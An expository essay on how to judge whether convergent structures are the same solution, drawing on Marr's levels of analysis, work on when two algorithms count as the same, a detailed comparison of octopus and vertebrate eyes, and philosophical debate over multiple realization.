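# At what level of description do convergent structures count as the same solution?

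## Marr's three levels and the question of sameness

Two lineages converge when they independently arrive at similar structures or behaviour. Biologists use the term for evolution, but it also fits artificial neural networks, where two separate training runs can produce similar internal machinery. The camera eye is a textbook case. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design* (2026) recounts how it evolved independently in vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses). In both, a lens projects an image onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells, so one can fairly call the two eyes the same solution to the problem of seeing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts an argument in which the philosopher Mark Couch pointed out that the two eyes have different visual pigments, retinas and ways of focusing. One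 can just as fairly call them different solutions, and both statements are true because they rest on different descriptions of an eye.

The biologist Losos defined convergence as the "independent evolution of similar features in different evolutionary lineages", a definition that *A host driven parasitoid syndrome* adopts. The definition does not specify how similar two features must be or in what respect. Some biologists add that natural selection must have produced the similarity. It seems better to leave that requirement out, since whether the task produced the similarity should be investigated case by case. The kind of similarity also matters for biology more broadly. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, raise the possibility that convergence reflects limits on the diversity of life, and a limit on what organs do would be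 a different discovery from a limit on how they do it.

### The cash register

A widely used vocabulary for these descriptions comes from the study of vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision* (1982), David Marr argued that we must understand any information-processing machine at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The computational level describes what the cash register does and why. The register adds, which means it takes a pair of numbers such as 3 and 4 to a single number, 7, whatever numerals are used to write them. To explain why it adds rather than multiplies, Marr pointed to rules that shoppers already accept. Buying nothing costs nothing. The order of the goods does not change the total, and neither does splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the shopper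 with the same amount of money as before. Marr held that these rules define addition, but ordinary addition is not the only operation that satisfies them. A register whose total wrapped round to zero at 100 dollars, like the hours on a clock, would obey all four. A shopkeeper would reject that register, but for reasons the rules do not include. Even in the simplest example, then, one has to check how fully the stated task specifies the operation.

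The algorithmic level describes how the register adds by specifying a representation for numbers and a procedure that works on it. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten, binary makes it easy to see whether it is a power of two, and Roman numerals make multiplication very awkward. With decimal numerals, the usual procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. Other procedures would work on the same numerals, and an engineer might prefer one for its speed and another because it tolerates small errors in the data.

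The implementation level concerns the physical parts. A register might hold its digits as positions of ten-notch metal wheels or as electrical states in a circuit. A child who adds on paper from right to left, carrying as she goes, may follow the same algorithm as the register without sharing any of its physical parts.

Marr described the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The hardware makes some algorithms more efficient than others, and the task rules many out, but a wide choice remains at each level. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for stereo vision, the matching of the left eye's image with the right eye's, based on the same computational theory. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the first but uses something roughly like the second. Correct answers under easy conditions would not have distinguished the two, but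 experiments can tell algorithms apart because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information.

### Sameness as a rule for sorting

A child adding with a pencil, a mechanical till with decimal wheels, and a computer that adds in binary all belong to the same class if we sort them by what they compute. The child and the till still belong together if we sort by procedure, but the computer does not. All three are different if we sort by parts.

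Mathematicians call a sorting rule of this kind an equivalence relation. It must meet three conditions: everything is the same as itself; if A is the same as B, then B is the same as A; and if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Any such rule divides a collection into classes, with each thing in exactly one class. One rule is finer than another if any two things that are the same under the first are also the same under the second. Moving to a finer rule can split the old classes but never merges them, which is why the adders went from one class to two to three.

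Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, describes the same nesting for computer programs. Two students who implement mergesort (split a list, sort the halves, merge them) will write different programs for the same algorithm. Mergesort and quicksort (pick an element, divide the list into smaller and larger items, repeat) are different algorithms for the same function, sorting. Yanofsky defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially" the same, for instance because they differ only in the order of two unrelated operations.

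Whether Marr's levels nest like this depends on what "same implementation" means. The philosopher Ron McClamrock gives the example of an air valve in a carburettor, which is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them. Identical parts can do different jobs, so a rule that looked at parts alone could group systems with different functions together instead of subdividing each functional group. In the sense that matters for convergence, two systems share an implementation when similar parts carry out the same steps.

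Sorting systems into same and different becomes trivial when the description is very coarse or very fine. At a coarse enough level, everything that succeeds counts as the same. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro observed that camera eyes and compound eyes share the law that both enable their owners to see, and he called such laws "numbingly dull", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records. They are dull because anyone who selects only working eyes has already guaranteed that they all see. No two things are the same if the description is fine enough, since even two tills from one production line differ in their scratches, and two programs differ if one has an extra blank space. A claim of convergence has content only at the levels in between, where the systems could have differed but did not.

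### Why no sorting rule is the natural one

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no intermediate rule for the sameness of algorithms has a special claim to be the right one. Their leading example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. One version subtracts the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, and the answer is 6. The other version divides and keeps the remainders, which for 48 and 18 are 12 and then 6, and it gives the answer 6 because 6 divides 12 exactly. Most mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, yet they pass through different states, and a child who has not learned division can carry out only the first. The difference can also disappear at a lower level of description. On a Turing machine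 (a bare theoretical model of a computer) that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program.

Whether two programs count as the same algorithm also depends on purpose. A programmer short of memory will treat them as different if one uses far more space, while a mathematician who wants the idea for a proof will ignore that difference. Blass and colleagues find a problem even when the person and the purpose are fixed. Quicksort works better if the dividing element is the median of three items from the list. Nobody would call it a new algorithm if the sample grew from three items to five, or from five to seven. But if the sample keeps growing, it eventually includes the entire list, and finding the median is then practically as hard as sorting. Neighbouring versions seem to be the same algorithm, but the first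 and last do not, so "differs only trivially" is not transitive and cannot be an equivalence relation.

Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a distance between programs. A chain of rewriting rules turns the first program into the second, and each rule must preserve the function of every program it could be applied to, not just the two being compared. A rule's complexity is the length of its shortest description, and a chain's complexity is that of its most complex rule. The distance between two programs is the complexity of the least complex chain connecting them. Doubrovinski proves that, for any function, the distance between two programs that compute it can be arbitrarily large.

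Unfortunately, two programs can be far apart only if their agreement cannot be proved in a given sound system, which excludes pairs one would want, such as mergesort and quicksort. Starting from a mergesort program, a chain can add an inert comment, character by character, containing the text of a quicksort program and a formal proof that the two programs agree. One short rule then checks the proof and, if it is valid, switches to the program in the comment. Doubrovinski argues that a safe switch needs a rule that grows with the programs, but the rule can stay short because the proof is in the comment. Mergesort and quicksort are therefore within a fixed distance of each other, as are any two programs whose agreement can be proved in the system.

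*On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) makes a more modest attempt, and a better one. It considers only programs that turn bit strings of one fixed length into bit strings of another, and defines a relation that captures the intuition of algorithmic equivalence "to a reasonable degree". That aim seems about right, because we can state a rule and apply it consistently to every case even though we can't settle disputes by appealing to what "the same algorithm" really means.

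### Level and grain

A level also belongs to a system, and the investigator chooses the system. Adding two digits and passing on a carry is a step in the algorithm of the whole till, but it is the function of the single wheel that does the adding, and one can ask what procedure and parts the wheel uses to do it. McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, makes the point with software. A Lisp program may call for the first item on a list as a single operation, while another program underneath fetches the item in any of several ways. McClamrock argues that the number of such layers in a brain or a computer is an empirical matter, and that Marr's questions apply again at each one. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, also distinguish Marr's levels, which are kinds of analysis, from levels that run from wholes down to parts. The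 number of levels is not fixed at three either, since Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had counted four, including a separate level at which one commits an algorithm to particular mechanisms.

People who overlook this can argue without actually disagreeing. McClamrock describes a 1985 dispute in which the psychologist Donald Broadbent classed neural-network models of the mind as mere implementation, and the modellers James McClelland and David Rumelhart replied that their models described the algorithmic level. Both sides could have been right if they were talking about systems of different sizes.

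Descriptions at the same level can differ in grain, meaning how finely they distinguish cases. At the computational level, a coarse description might say that two eyes both form images, while a finer one lists the light each responds to and how fast. Eyes that match on the coarse description may differ on the finer one. Descriptions of physical parts vary in grain too. *Combing Transcriptomes for Secrets of Deep-Sea Survival* describes a hypothetical case in which two species have adapted to the same conditions through a chain of three enzymes. The species may have changed different enzymes in the chain, the same enzyme at different sites, or the same site in the same enzyme. All of these are facts about implementation, and "the same mechanism" could mean any of them. Biologists dispute which it should mean when they try to define parallel evolution as recurrence by the same genetic mechanism.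 *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* (2026), for example, raises the question of whether two different mutations in one gene should count.

It is easy to bias a comparison, usually without meaning to, through the choice of grain, or level of detail. If one describes what two brains do in broad terms but their tissue in minute detail, one will always find a single function with two mechanisms. Philosophers who doubt that such cases are common have emphasized this problem. The remedy is to state the grain before making the comparison.

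### What to ask of each case

Once we fix the system, the level and the grain, we can ask what any pair shares and how the two differ. We can then ask whether the task required the shared part, or whether it came from physics, ancestry or the procedure that trained both systems.

A circuit that Bechtel and Shagrir discuss shows why this last question needs separate treatment. To hold the eyes on target, the brain must turn signals about how fast the eyes are moving into signals about where they should be. Position is the integral of velocity, the running sum of all the small movements, so a circuit that computed something else would send the eyes to the wrong place. Any animal that steers its eyes from such signals must therefore integrate them. But in cats, monkeys and goldfish, the circuit for horizontal movements also appears to sit in the same two clusters of cells in the brainstem. Integration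 doesn't require this arrangement, and since all three animals are vertebrates, they probably inherited it.

Shared ancestry is hard to rule out entirely. All known life is related, as *Addressing convergence in the emerging era of structural phylogenetics* (2026) stresses, so "independent" can only mean that the lineages acquired the feature separately. Bats and toothed whales each evolved echolocation, but some of the genetic changes occurred at the same places in the genome, and both lineages had already inherited mammalian genes.

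Two systems can be alike because of their physical makeup rather than their task. Marr noted that nerve fibres are easy to add because they grow individually and in three dimensions, whereas manufacturers lay wires more or less flat, which favours serial processing. Two brains might therefore both work in parallel because of what they are made from, even on a task that a serial machine does well. Similarly, two neural networks trained on the same data by the same method have a good deal in common, apart from any similarity due to the task.

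Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the task the same and varying the other possible causes. For example, they can compare animals whose common ancestor lacked the organ, or train networks of different designs on different data. Similarity that persists is better evidence that the task is responsible, though some other shared cause may remain. For certain tasks, mathematicians can prove that success across a broad class of environments requires a particular structure. Such results are called selection theorems.

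## The camera eyes of octopuses and vertebrates

The last common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no image-forming eye, as Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are molluscs, so their eyes arose separately from those of vertebrates. The ancestor probably had light-sensitive cells, though, and both lineages inherited genes for making them. Some components of the two eyes may therefore match because they come from that ancestor.

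The easiest way to compare the eyes is to follow light through each one, from the front surface to the first circuits that process the image. A fish is a better comparison for the octopus than a human, because an eye has to work differently in water than in air.

### Bending light under water

Light changes direction when it crosses at an angle into a material that slows it by a different amount. The refractive index measures this slowing and is about 1.00 for air and 1.33 for water. In air, the human cornea (the curved front surface of the eye) does about two-thirds of the eye's focusing. Under water, a cornea hardly bends light because its index is close to that of the water in front of it and the fluid behind it, so a fish or an octopus has to focus almost entirely with its lens. A more strongly curved lens bends light more, and a sphere is the most strongly curved lens of a given width.

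A sphere of uniform material would still make a poor lens. Its focal length, the distance from its centre to the sharp image of a far-off object, is

f = nR / 2(n − 1)

where R is the radius of the sphere and n is the index of the lens divided by the index of water. The centre of a fish lens has an index of about 1.52. A uniform sphere with that index would have an n of about 1.14 and a focal length of about 4 radii. It would also suffer from spherical aberration, which means that rays entering near the edge bend too much and come together closer to the lens than the central rays do. The image would be blurred wherever the retina stood.

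Fish lenses avoid both problems because their index falls smoothly, from about 1.52 at the centre to about 1.38 at the surface. Light bends continuously inside such a lens, which shortens the focal length to about 2.5 radii. Rays near the edge pass only through the outer layers, where the index is lower, so with the right gradient they meet the central rays at a single point. A uniform sphere would need an index of about 1.66 to reach the same focal length, and it would still blur the image.

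The German physicist Ludwig Matthiessen found the ratio of about 2.5 in fish in the 1880s. Octopus and squid lenses are also graded spheres, with a ratio close to the same value. Photographers use a related measure, the focal ratio, which is the focal length divided by the width of the opening. With the pupil fully open, the focal ratio of these eyes is 2.5 radii over 2 radii, or 1.25, compared with about 2 for a uniform sphere. Since the brightness of an image falls with the square of the focal ratio, the graded lens gives an image about two and a half times as bright. Besides having a lens, the two eyes share its spherical shape, the way its refractive index varies from centre to edge, and a ratio that one would not expect just from knowing that both eyes form images.

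### What the lens is made of, and how it moves

The gradient arises because protein is most concentrated at the centre of the lens. Biologists call the abundant proteins of a lens crystallins, whether or not they are related. The α-crystallins of vertebrates belong to a family of heat-shock proteins, which stop other proteins from clumping. Squid lenses contain two other kinds, as Gavriouchkina and colleagues confirmed in the bobtail squid *Euprymna berryi*. One derives from glutathione S-transferase, an enzyme that helps cells dispose of toxins, and the other resembles the enzyme aldehyde dehydrogenase. This squid's genome has 193 copies of the gene for the first kind, clustered on two chromosomes.

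The two lenses also form differently. A vertebrate embryo pinches off a ball of surface cells, which lengthen and fill with crystallin. In a squid, cells at the edge of the retina secrete the lens. *The inverted retina and the evolution of vertebrates* describes the octopus lens as forming where two successive infoldings of the surface tissue meet. A good lens needs proteins that stay dissolved and transparent at very high concentrations, and evidently proteins of quite different ancestry can do that.

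Whether octopuses and vertebrates focus their eyes in the same way depends on the vertebrate. Humans change the shape of the lens. Fish and cephalopods have firm, round lenses and move them towards or away from the retina, as one moves the lens of a camera. Mark Couch counted focusing among the differences between octopus and vertebrate eyes, which is right if the vertebrate is a human. Fish and octopuses use the same method at this level of description, and only the muscles that carry it out differ.

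### Two ways round

The similarity largely ends at the back of the eye. In an octopus or squid, light falls directly on the photoreceptors, the cells that detect it, and anatomists call such a retina everted. *The Eye of the Common Octopus (Octopus vulgaris)* describes a retina that consists mainly of photoreceptors, each with its own axon (the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals) running straight to the optic lobes, two large brain lobes behind the eyes.

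The vertebrate retina is inverted, with its photoreceptors at the back, pointing away from the light. *Functional Genomics of the Retina to Elucidate its Construction and Deconstruction* describes three layers of nerve cells with two layers of connections between them. Light has to cross most of this tissue to reach the photoreceptors. The ganglion cells, which send the retina's signals to the brain, are on its inner side, so their axons have to pass back through it to leave the eye. There are no photoreceptors where the axons leave, which creates a blind spot. Octopuses have no blind spot because their axons leave from behind the photoreceptors.

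The orientation of the photoreceptors follows from how each embryo builds its eye. Dan-Eric Nilsson explains in Lund University's *One-eyed creature gave rise to our modern eyes* that the vertebrate retina develops from the brain, while the eyes of squid and insects start in the skin on the sides of the head. The brain begins as a hollow tube, and the light-sensitive ends of the future photoreceptors point into the hollow. When part of the tube bulges outwards and folds into a cup, those ends face the back of the eye. When a patch of skin sinks into a cup, its outer surface still faces the light.

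### Opposite signals from the same first step

A photoreceptor catches more light if more pigment lies in the light's path. Because the pigment sits in membrane, photoreceptors in both eyes contain a lot of membrane, but they arrange it in different structures. Vertebrate rods and cones are ciliary photoreceptors, which extend a modified cilium (a hair-like projection) filled with stacked or folded membrane. Cephalopod photoreceptors are rhabdomeric, meaning their membrane forms dense rows of tiny tubes called microvilli.

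In both octopuses and vertebrates, detection starts with an opsin, a protein that holds a small light-absorbing molecule called retinal. A photon straightens the bent retinal, which changes the opsin's shape. In a vertebrate rod, the opsin activates an enzyme that breaks down cyclic GMP, a molecule that holds channels in the cell's outer membrane open. The channels close, fewer positive ions flow in, the inside of the cell becomes more negative, and the cell releases less of its chemical messenger. In a cephalopod photoreceptor, the opsin acts through a protein called Gq and the enzyme phospholipase C to open channels. The inside of the cell becomes more positive, the opposite of the vertebrate response, and the cell sends impulses down its axon.

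Lamb (2009), in *Evolution of vertebrate retinal photoreception*, warns against treating the two kinds of photoreceptor as wholly distinct. Both have opsins, which descend from a common ancestral protein. Gavriouchkina and colleagues found that the squid's photoreceptors use glutamate as their messenger, as rods and cones do, while those of flies use histamine. They suggest that glutamate may be the ancestral messenger. If they are right, squid and vertebrate eyes both use glutamate because they inherited it, and the similarity is not evidence of what vision requires.

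Cephalopod photoreceptors, unlike most vertebrate ones, are sensitive to the polarization of light. Light waves can vibrate in any direction across their line of travel, and in polarized light one direction dominates. Retinal absorbs light best when the vibration runs along the molecule's length. In microvilli, the retinal molecules lie mostly along the tube, so a photoreceptor with parallel microvilli responds most strongly to one direction of polarization. *Lateralization of retinal structure correlated with behavioral lateralization in the oval squid* describes squid photoreceptors with this arrangement. In a rod, light strikes the membrane face-on and the pigment molecules can turn freely within it, so the rod responds about equally to every direction of polarization.

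Most cephalopods have only one visual pigment and probably cannot see colour, which many vertebrates see well. The bobtail squid has two types of photoreceptor with different opsins, but Gavriouchkina and colleagues think these could serve polarization vision rather than colour vision. Cephalopod and vertebrate eyes therefore share a function only when it is described coarsely, as forming images. A finer description that listed the properties of light each eye detects would separate them even at the computational level.

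### The retina behind the retina

In vertebrates, image processing begins in the retina. Photoreceptors pass their signals to bipolar cells, which pass them to ganglion cells. Horizontal and amacrine cells make sideways connections that let one part of the retina dampen the response of neighbouring parts. As a result, edges in the image produce a much stronger signal than uniform areas.

The squid retina has no such go-between cells (interneurons). If the squid has a counterpart to them, it lies in the outer layer, or cortex, of the optic lobe, where two sheets of cell bodies enclose a sheet of connections. The anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal thought this cortex so similar to the inner part of a vertebrate retina that he called it *la retina profunda*, the deep retina. J. Z. Young later supported the comparison with detailed studies of octopus and squid, and also described cells that seemed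 to send signals from the lobe back to the eye.

Cajal and Young worked from the shapes and positions of cells, while Gavriouchkina and colleagues tested the idea with gene activity. They separated bobtail squid tissue into single cells and recorded which genes each cell was using. The atlas covers 98,537 cells, although about 38,000 came from blood and from parts of the brain outside the optic lobes. In the retina they identified only four cell types, two of which were photoreceptors. In the adult optic lobe they found 26 major cell populations, 22 of which were nerve cells. Twelve of those 22 used dopamine as a messenger, whereas dopamine does not predominate in this way in vertebrate or fly brains.

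The preprint and the published article describe the implications for the deep retina differently. The preprint, *A single cell atlas of bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, reports dozens of cell types that "cannot be placed in simple correspondence" with those of vertebrates or flies, and presents this as evidence against Cajal and Young. The 2025 article concludes that a signal from the lobe to the eye supports the functional analogy between the lobe's cortex and the inner retina.

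The two statements are compatible, because two tissues can do similar work without having matching cells. The published article still contains the evidence for the preprint's denial. When Gavriouchkina and colleagues compared their squid cells with cells from chicken retinas, fly optic lobes and the visual areas of mouse brains, the nerve cells grouped mostly by species and by chemical messenger. The few matches across species depended on the method. By overall gene activity, two of the dopamine-using squid populations matched the chicken's bipolar cells and photoreceptors, but three genes typical of bipolar cells were active in different squid populations, which use glutamate or acetylcholine. Gavriouchkina and colleagues add that even the activity of these shared genes does not imply a similar role in processing.

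The evidence for the analogy is narrower than the word "functional" suggests, and concerns a small signalling molecule called FMRF-amide. Antibodies detected it in the squid's retina, but there was no trace there of the RNA needed to make it. That RNA was abundant in the optic lobe, in cells that fit Young's description of the ones projecting to the eye. The lobe therefore probably makes FMRF-amide and sends it to the retina. Vertebrate horizontal cells also send signals back to photoreceptors, which dampens neighbouring parts of the image. Gavriouchkina and colleagues say that the squid's signal may do the same or may adjust the photoreceptors' sensitivity, but that its function is unknown.

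Recordings of activity give more direct evidence of what the lobe computes. In octopuses, cells of the optic lobe respond to small spots of light and to small dark spots, and the responses form a map of the visual field. Vertebrate retinas also have separate ON cells for light and OFF cells for dark. But the two animals must produce this representation in opposite ways. Light makes a vertebrate rod less active, so one class of bipolar cells reverses the signal to produce ON responses. Octopus photoreceptors become more active in light, so the signal must instead be reversed to produce OFF responses. In Marr's terms, the two share a representation at the algorithmic level but differ in the steps that produce it. It is not yet known how far the similarity extends beyond ON and OFF cells. Songco-Casey, Coffing and colleagues, who made a similar atlas of the octopus optic lobe, stress how differently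 the cephalopod brain is organized and how little anyone knows about its cell types.

### Old genes in new eyes

Many of the genes active in octopus and vertebrate eyes correspond, even though the cells may not. In 2004, Ogura and colleagues compared the genes active in octopus and human eyes to see whether similar organs used similar genes. Gavriouchkina and colleagues cite earlier work which found that more than 60% of the transcripts (the working copies of genes) in the octopus eye had counterparts in vertebrate eyes.

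This figure does not measure convergence, because most of the genes that mark nerve cells in the squid's retina and optic lobe belong to families that already existed in the common ancestor of nearly all animals with a left and a right side. Two eyes that inherited these families will share genes even if neither task nor physics favoured them. The amount of sharing also depends on whether genes are compared by family or by individual copy. Of the 3,759 genes that distinguish one squid cell type from another, 2,342 (about 62%) had duplicated since that ancestor, many of them within the cephalopods, so squid and vertebrates often use different copies from the same gene families.

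The atlas also did not find the well-known eye-building genes acting together. *Pax6*, the best known of them, was only faintly active in the squid's photoreceptors. This is weak evidence about how the eye originates, because the retinal cells came from adults and much of these genes' activity occurs in the embryo.

Studies of embryos give some support to a shared method of construction. Live Science's *Squid and human brains develop the same way despite diverging 500 million years ago* reports that Kristen Koenig's group at Harvard watched nerve tissue form in squid embryos and found the process very similar to the vertebrate one. Koenig suggested that the two lineages independently came to use the same mechanisms to build large nervous systems, and that these mechanisms may be important for building such systems in general. To establish this as convergence in how an organ grows, one would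 have to show that the common ancestor did not already grow its smaller nervous system in the same way.

### Is the vertebrate retina a mistake?

Biologists have often presented the inverted retina as bad design. If the everted retina were simply better, there would have been one best solution for both lineages, and vertebrates would have missed it. Lents (2023), in *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina*, defends the bad-design view, while granting that vertebrate retinas have sophisticated features that cephalopod retinas lack. He proposes that the reflective layer behind the retina of many nocturnal animals, which makes their eyes shine in headlights, evolved to make up for light lost before it reaches the photoreceptors. The argument seems weak, since a reflective layer sends light back through the photoreceptors whichever way they face.

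Baden and Nilsson (2022), in *Is our retina really upside down?*, argue that the inverted retina has small drawbacks and considerable benefits. The blind spot takes up about 1% of the human visual field, and the other eye covers it. Birds of prey have the sharpest sight of any animal despite their inverted retinas, and the physics of light usually limits how sharply vertebrates see before the tissue in front of the photoreceptors does. Some of that tissue helps light reach the photoreceptors. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes funnel-shaped support cells, called Müller cells, that run through the layers in the direction of the light and can carry it to the photoreceptors.

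According to Baden and Nilsson, the main benefit of an inverted retina is room for early processing. Neighbouring points in a natural scene tend to look alike, so most of the photoreceptors' output is redundant. A circuit inside the eye can discard much of this redundancy before the signal leaves, which saves energy and keeps the optic nerve thin enough for the eye to turn easily. An eye needs some distance between the lens and photoreceptors anyway, and an inverted retina can fit its circuits in that space. In a zebrafish larva, the ganglion cells press against the lens. An everted retina would have to keep the same circuits behind the photoreceptors, which would make the eye larger.

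Kröger and Biehlmaier (2009) had made the argument about space in *Space-saving advantage of an inverted retina*. They accept that the tissue scatters some light and blurs the image, but they present evidence that the saving outweighs this, especially in small eyes. The advantage therefore depends on eye size, and Baden and Nilsson do not claim that either orientation is better overall. Baden and Nilsson also say that vertebrates might never have exploited the benefits if their retina had started out the other way round. On that account, the benefits don't explain why the retina is inverted. Vertebrates inherited the orientation and then made good use of it, and they could also have seen with an everted retina.

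### Where the vertebrate wiring came from

If the task did not determine the wiring, evolutionary history may explain it. Kafetzis, Bok and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of the vertebrate retina by repurposing of a composite ancestral median eye*, start from the unusual mix of cells in the vertebrate retina. In most animals with left-right symmetry, rhabdomeric photoreceptors dominate the paired eyes, and ciliary ones sit near the midline, where they do not form images. Vertebrates see with ciliary rods and cones, but their ganglion, amacrine and horizontal cells appear to descend from rhabdomeric photoreceptors.

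Kafetzis and colleagues propose that an ancestor of the vertebrates began burrowing and filter-feeding and lost its paired eyes, but kept a light-sensitive organ on top of its head. This organ contained both ciliary and rhabdomeric cells. When the animal's descendants began to swim again, parts of the organ moved to the sides of the head and became the retinas, with their mixed circuitry already partly in place. Bipolar cells, which link the ciliary cells to the rhabdomeric ones, would then be older than the retina.

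An earlier reconstruction, in *Cis-regulatory basis of sister cell type divergence in the vertebrate retina* (2019), also derives the paired eyes from a midline organ but reverses the order of events. In it, photoreceptors first connected directly to ganglion cells, as they reportedly do in hagfish, and bipolar cells arose later in the paired eyes. Karthik Shekhar, a computational biologist who did not take part in the 2026 work, told The New York Times (2026) that its idea was compelling but not yet settled. He suggested comparing cells of the retina with those of the pineal gland, the surviving remnant of the midline organ, since a common origin should have left deep molecular similarities. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists say the hidden "third eye" inside your skull* that some cells may also have blended features of both lineages, which would make their descent harder to trace.

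If the proposal is broadly right, matching cells by descent gives a different answer from matching them by function. A squid photoreceptor does the job of a rod or cone, but its closest relative by descent in a vertebrate eye may be a ganglion cell, which also sends an axon to the brain. Gavriouchkina and colleagues found some similarity in gene activity between squid photoreceptors and vertebrate ganglion cells, which they attribute to melanopsin, a rhabdomeric opsin that some ganglion cells still use.

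### When physics limits the parts

The lenses of octopus and vertebrate eyes match in shape and gradient, even to a numerical ratio, but the two eyes use different procedures to extract ON and OFF signals. For an eye as a whole, the lens's shape and gradient are matters of implementation, one level below the procedure. One might instead expect convergence to fade steadily from function to parts, since selection acts on what an organ achieves and many arrangements of parts can achieve the same thing.

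The likely reason is that there are very few ways to focus light in water with materials an animal can make. If so, lenses should vary with the medium and be similar across lineages that share it, and this is generally true. Some marine snails and swimming worms have their own graded spherical lenses. Land vertebrates, whose corneas do much of the focusing, mostly have flatter lenses. Whales and seals descend from land mammals, but their lenses are nearly spherical again.

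Physics pushes eyes toward a spherical lens with a graded refractive index only when their task is demanding enough. The nautilus, a relative of the octopus, has no lens and forms an image through a small hole, like a pinhole camera. Narrowing the hole makes the image sharper but dimmer, and widening it does the reverse, so the image cannot be both bright and sharp. The graded lens becomes hard to avoid once the image has to be both, the eye has to be compact, and no available tissue has a refractive index much above 1.5.

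One could object to calling any of this implementation, because focusing is the function of the lens, and so the eyes merely share one more function, performed by a smaller system. McClamrock's point about choosing the system allows that description. But if we take the lens as the system, we still have to ask how it focuses. The lenses of both eyes do so in the same way, down to the gradient in refractive index, and differ only in their proteins. Any transparent protein that supplies the right index at each point will do, because light bends according to the index along its path.

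## Tests for calling two mechanisms the same

Octopus and fish lenses bend light in the same way but contain unrelated proteins. They could count as one mechanism made of two materials or as two mechanisms with the same effect, and choosing requires a rule about which differences matter. Philosophers have proposed several such rules since the 1960s, mostly while arguing about whether mental states are brain states, but the rules apply equally well to eyes.

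### From octopus pain to the problem of grain

In 1967, Hilary Putnam attacked the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem to feel pain, although their brains differ greatly. If pain were identical to a single physical state, that state would have to occur in all these animals exactly when they were in pain, which Putnam thought almost certainly false. He thought it more likely that different physical states realize pain, meaning that each does what a state must do to count as pain. Philosophers use the term multiple realization for cases like this, where relevantly different mechanisms carry out one kind of function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that convergent evolution supports the argument, because lineages that evolve a function separately will probably use different physical means.

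Jerry Fodor extended the argument to whole sciences in 1974. Reducing psychology to physics would require translating a law about pain into a law about a list of alternative states, such as one in mammals and another in molluscs. Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would count as a single kind in any physical science.

Neither argument comes with a rule for how different two mechanisms must be to count as distinct. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, suspected that the thesis owed its appeal to the lack of such a rule. People who say that humans and octopuses share a state of pain describe the pain coarsely and the brains finely. Bechtel and Mundale argued that if we describe both at the same level of detail, each function corresponds to one mechanism. Octopus and human eyes seem to support this. Described coarsely, both form images with a lens and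 a retina, but in finer detail they differ both in what they detect and in their photoreceptors.

The philosopher John Zerilli replies that nobody can follow this advice. One reason to agree is that functions and tissues have no common scale of fineness, so we can't tell whether "forms an image" is as coarse as "has a lens". Zerilli also thinks the advice misleadingly suggests that matching the grains virtually guarantees one mechanism per function. Octopus and fish lenses are a counterexample, because they share a function even when we describe it in detail, as bringing light to a sharp focus about 2.5 radii from the centre, yet a detailed description of their proteins shows that they differ. Mechanisms may also differ when we describe them coarsely, as Weiskopf (2011) points out in *The functional unity of special science kinds*. Zerilli concludes that we need a principled way to judge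 the differences between two cases, and he reads Lawrence Shapiro's work as an attempt to provide one.

### Differences that matter to the function

Shapiro's (2000) test is whether a difference between two mechanisms is causally relevant to their function. Two waiter's corkscrews may differ in colour, or one may be steel and the other aluminium, but neither difference affects how they remove corks, so Shapiro counts them as a single realization. A winged corkscrew counts as a different realization because it pulls the cork by different means.

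He then turned the test into a dilemma. If two mechanisms don't differ in causally relevant ways, they are one realization. If they do, they have so little in common that hardly any laws apply to both, and there is little reason to treat them as one kind of thing. Mark Couch made a related argument in 2004. He argued that anyone who claims multiple realization must show that the mechanisms differ in kind and that their functions are identical. Couch thought the functions of octopus and primate eyes are similar but not identical, because the eyes respond to different light and at different speeds. That is a fair objection to calling the whole eyes functionally identical, but it leaves open whether a part of each eye, such as the lens, does the same job.

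Shapiro and Thomas Polger later developed the test into four conditions, which they set out in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization*. Two types of thing, A and B, are multiple realizers of some kind if:

1. A and B belong to the same kind in one scientific model or classification, S1.
2. They belong to different kinds in another, S2.
3. The features that separate them in S2 are among the features that group them together in S1.
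4. The relevant difference between them in S2 is distinct from the variation that exists within the kind in S1.

Polger and Shapiro illustrate the conditions with watches. Digital and analogue watches are the same kind of thing to someone sorting watches from toasters, but different kinds to a jeweller who repairs them. The mechanisms the jeweller tells apart also make each watch keep time, which satisfies the third condition. An hourglass fails the first condition because it isn't enough like a watch. Two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length fail the fourth because watches of the same kind vary in that way. Shapiro gives a subtler example of two spring-driven watches, one fast and one slow because their springs differ in length. The difference in the springs explains only why one runs faster than the other, so the watches don't keep time by different means.

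Earlier versions of the fourth condition required the difference between the mechanisms to be "greater than" the difference in function. "Distinct from" is better because comparing the sizes of the two differences would again need a common scale.

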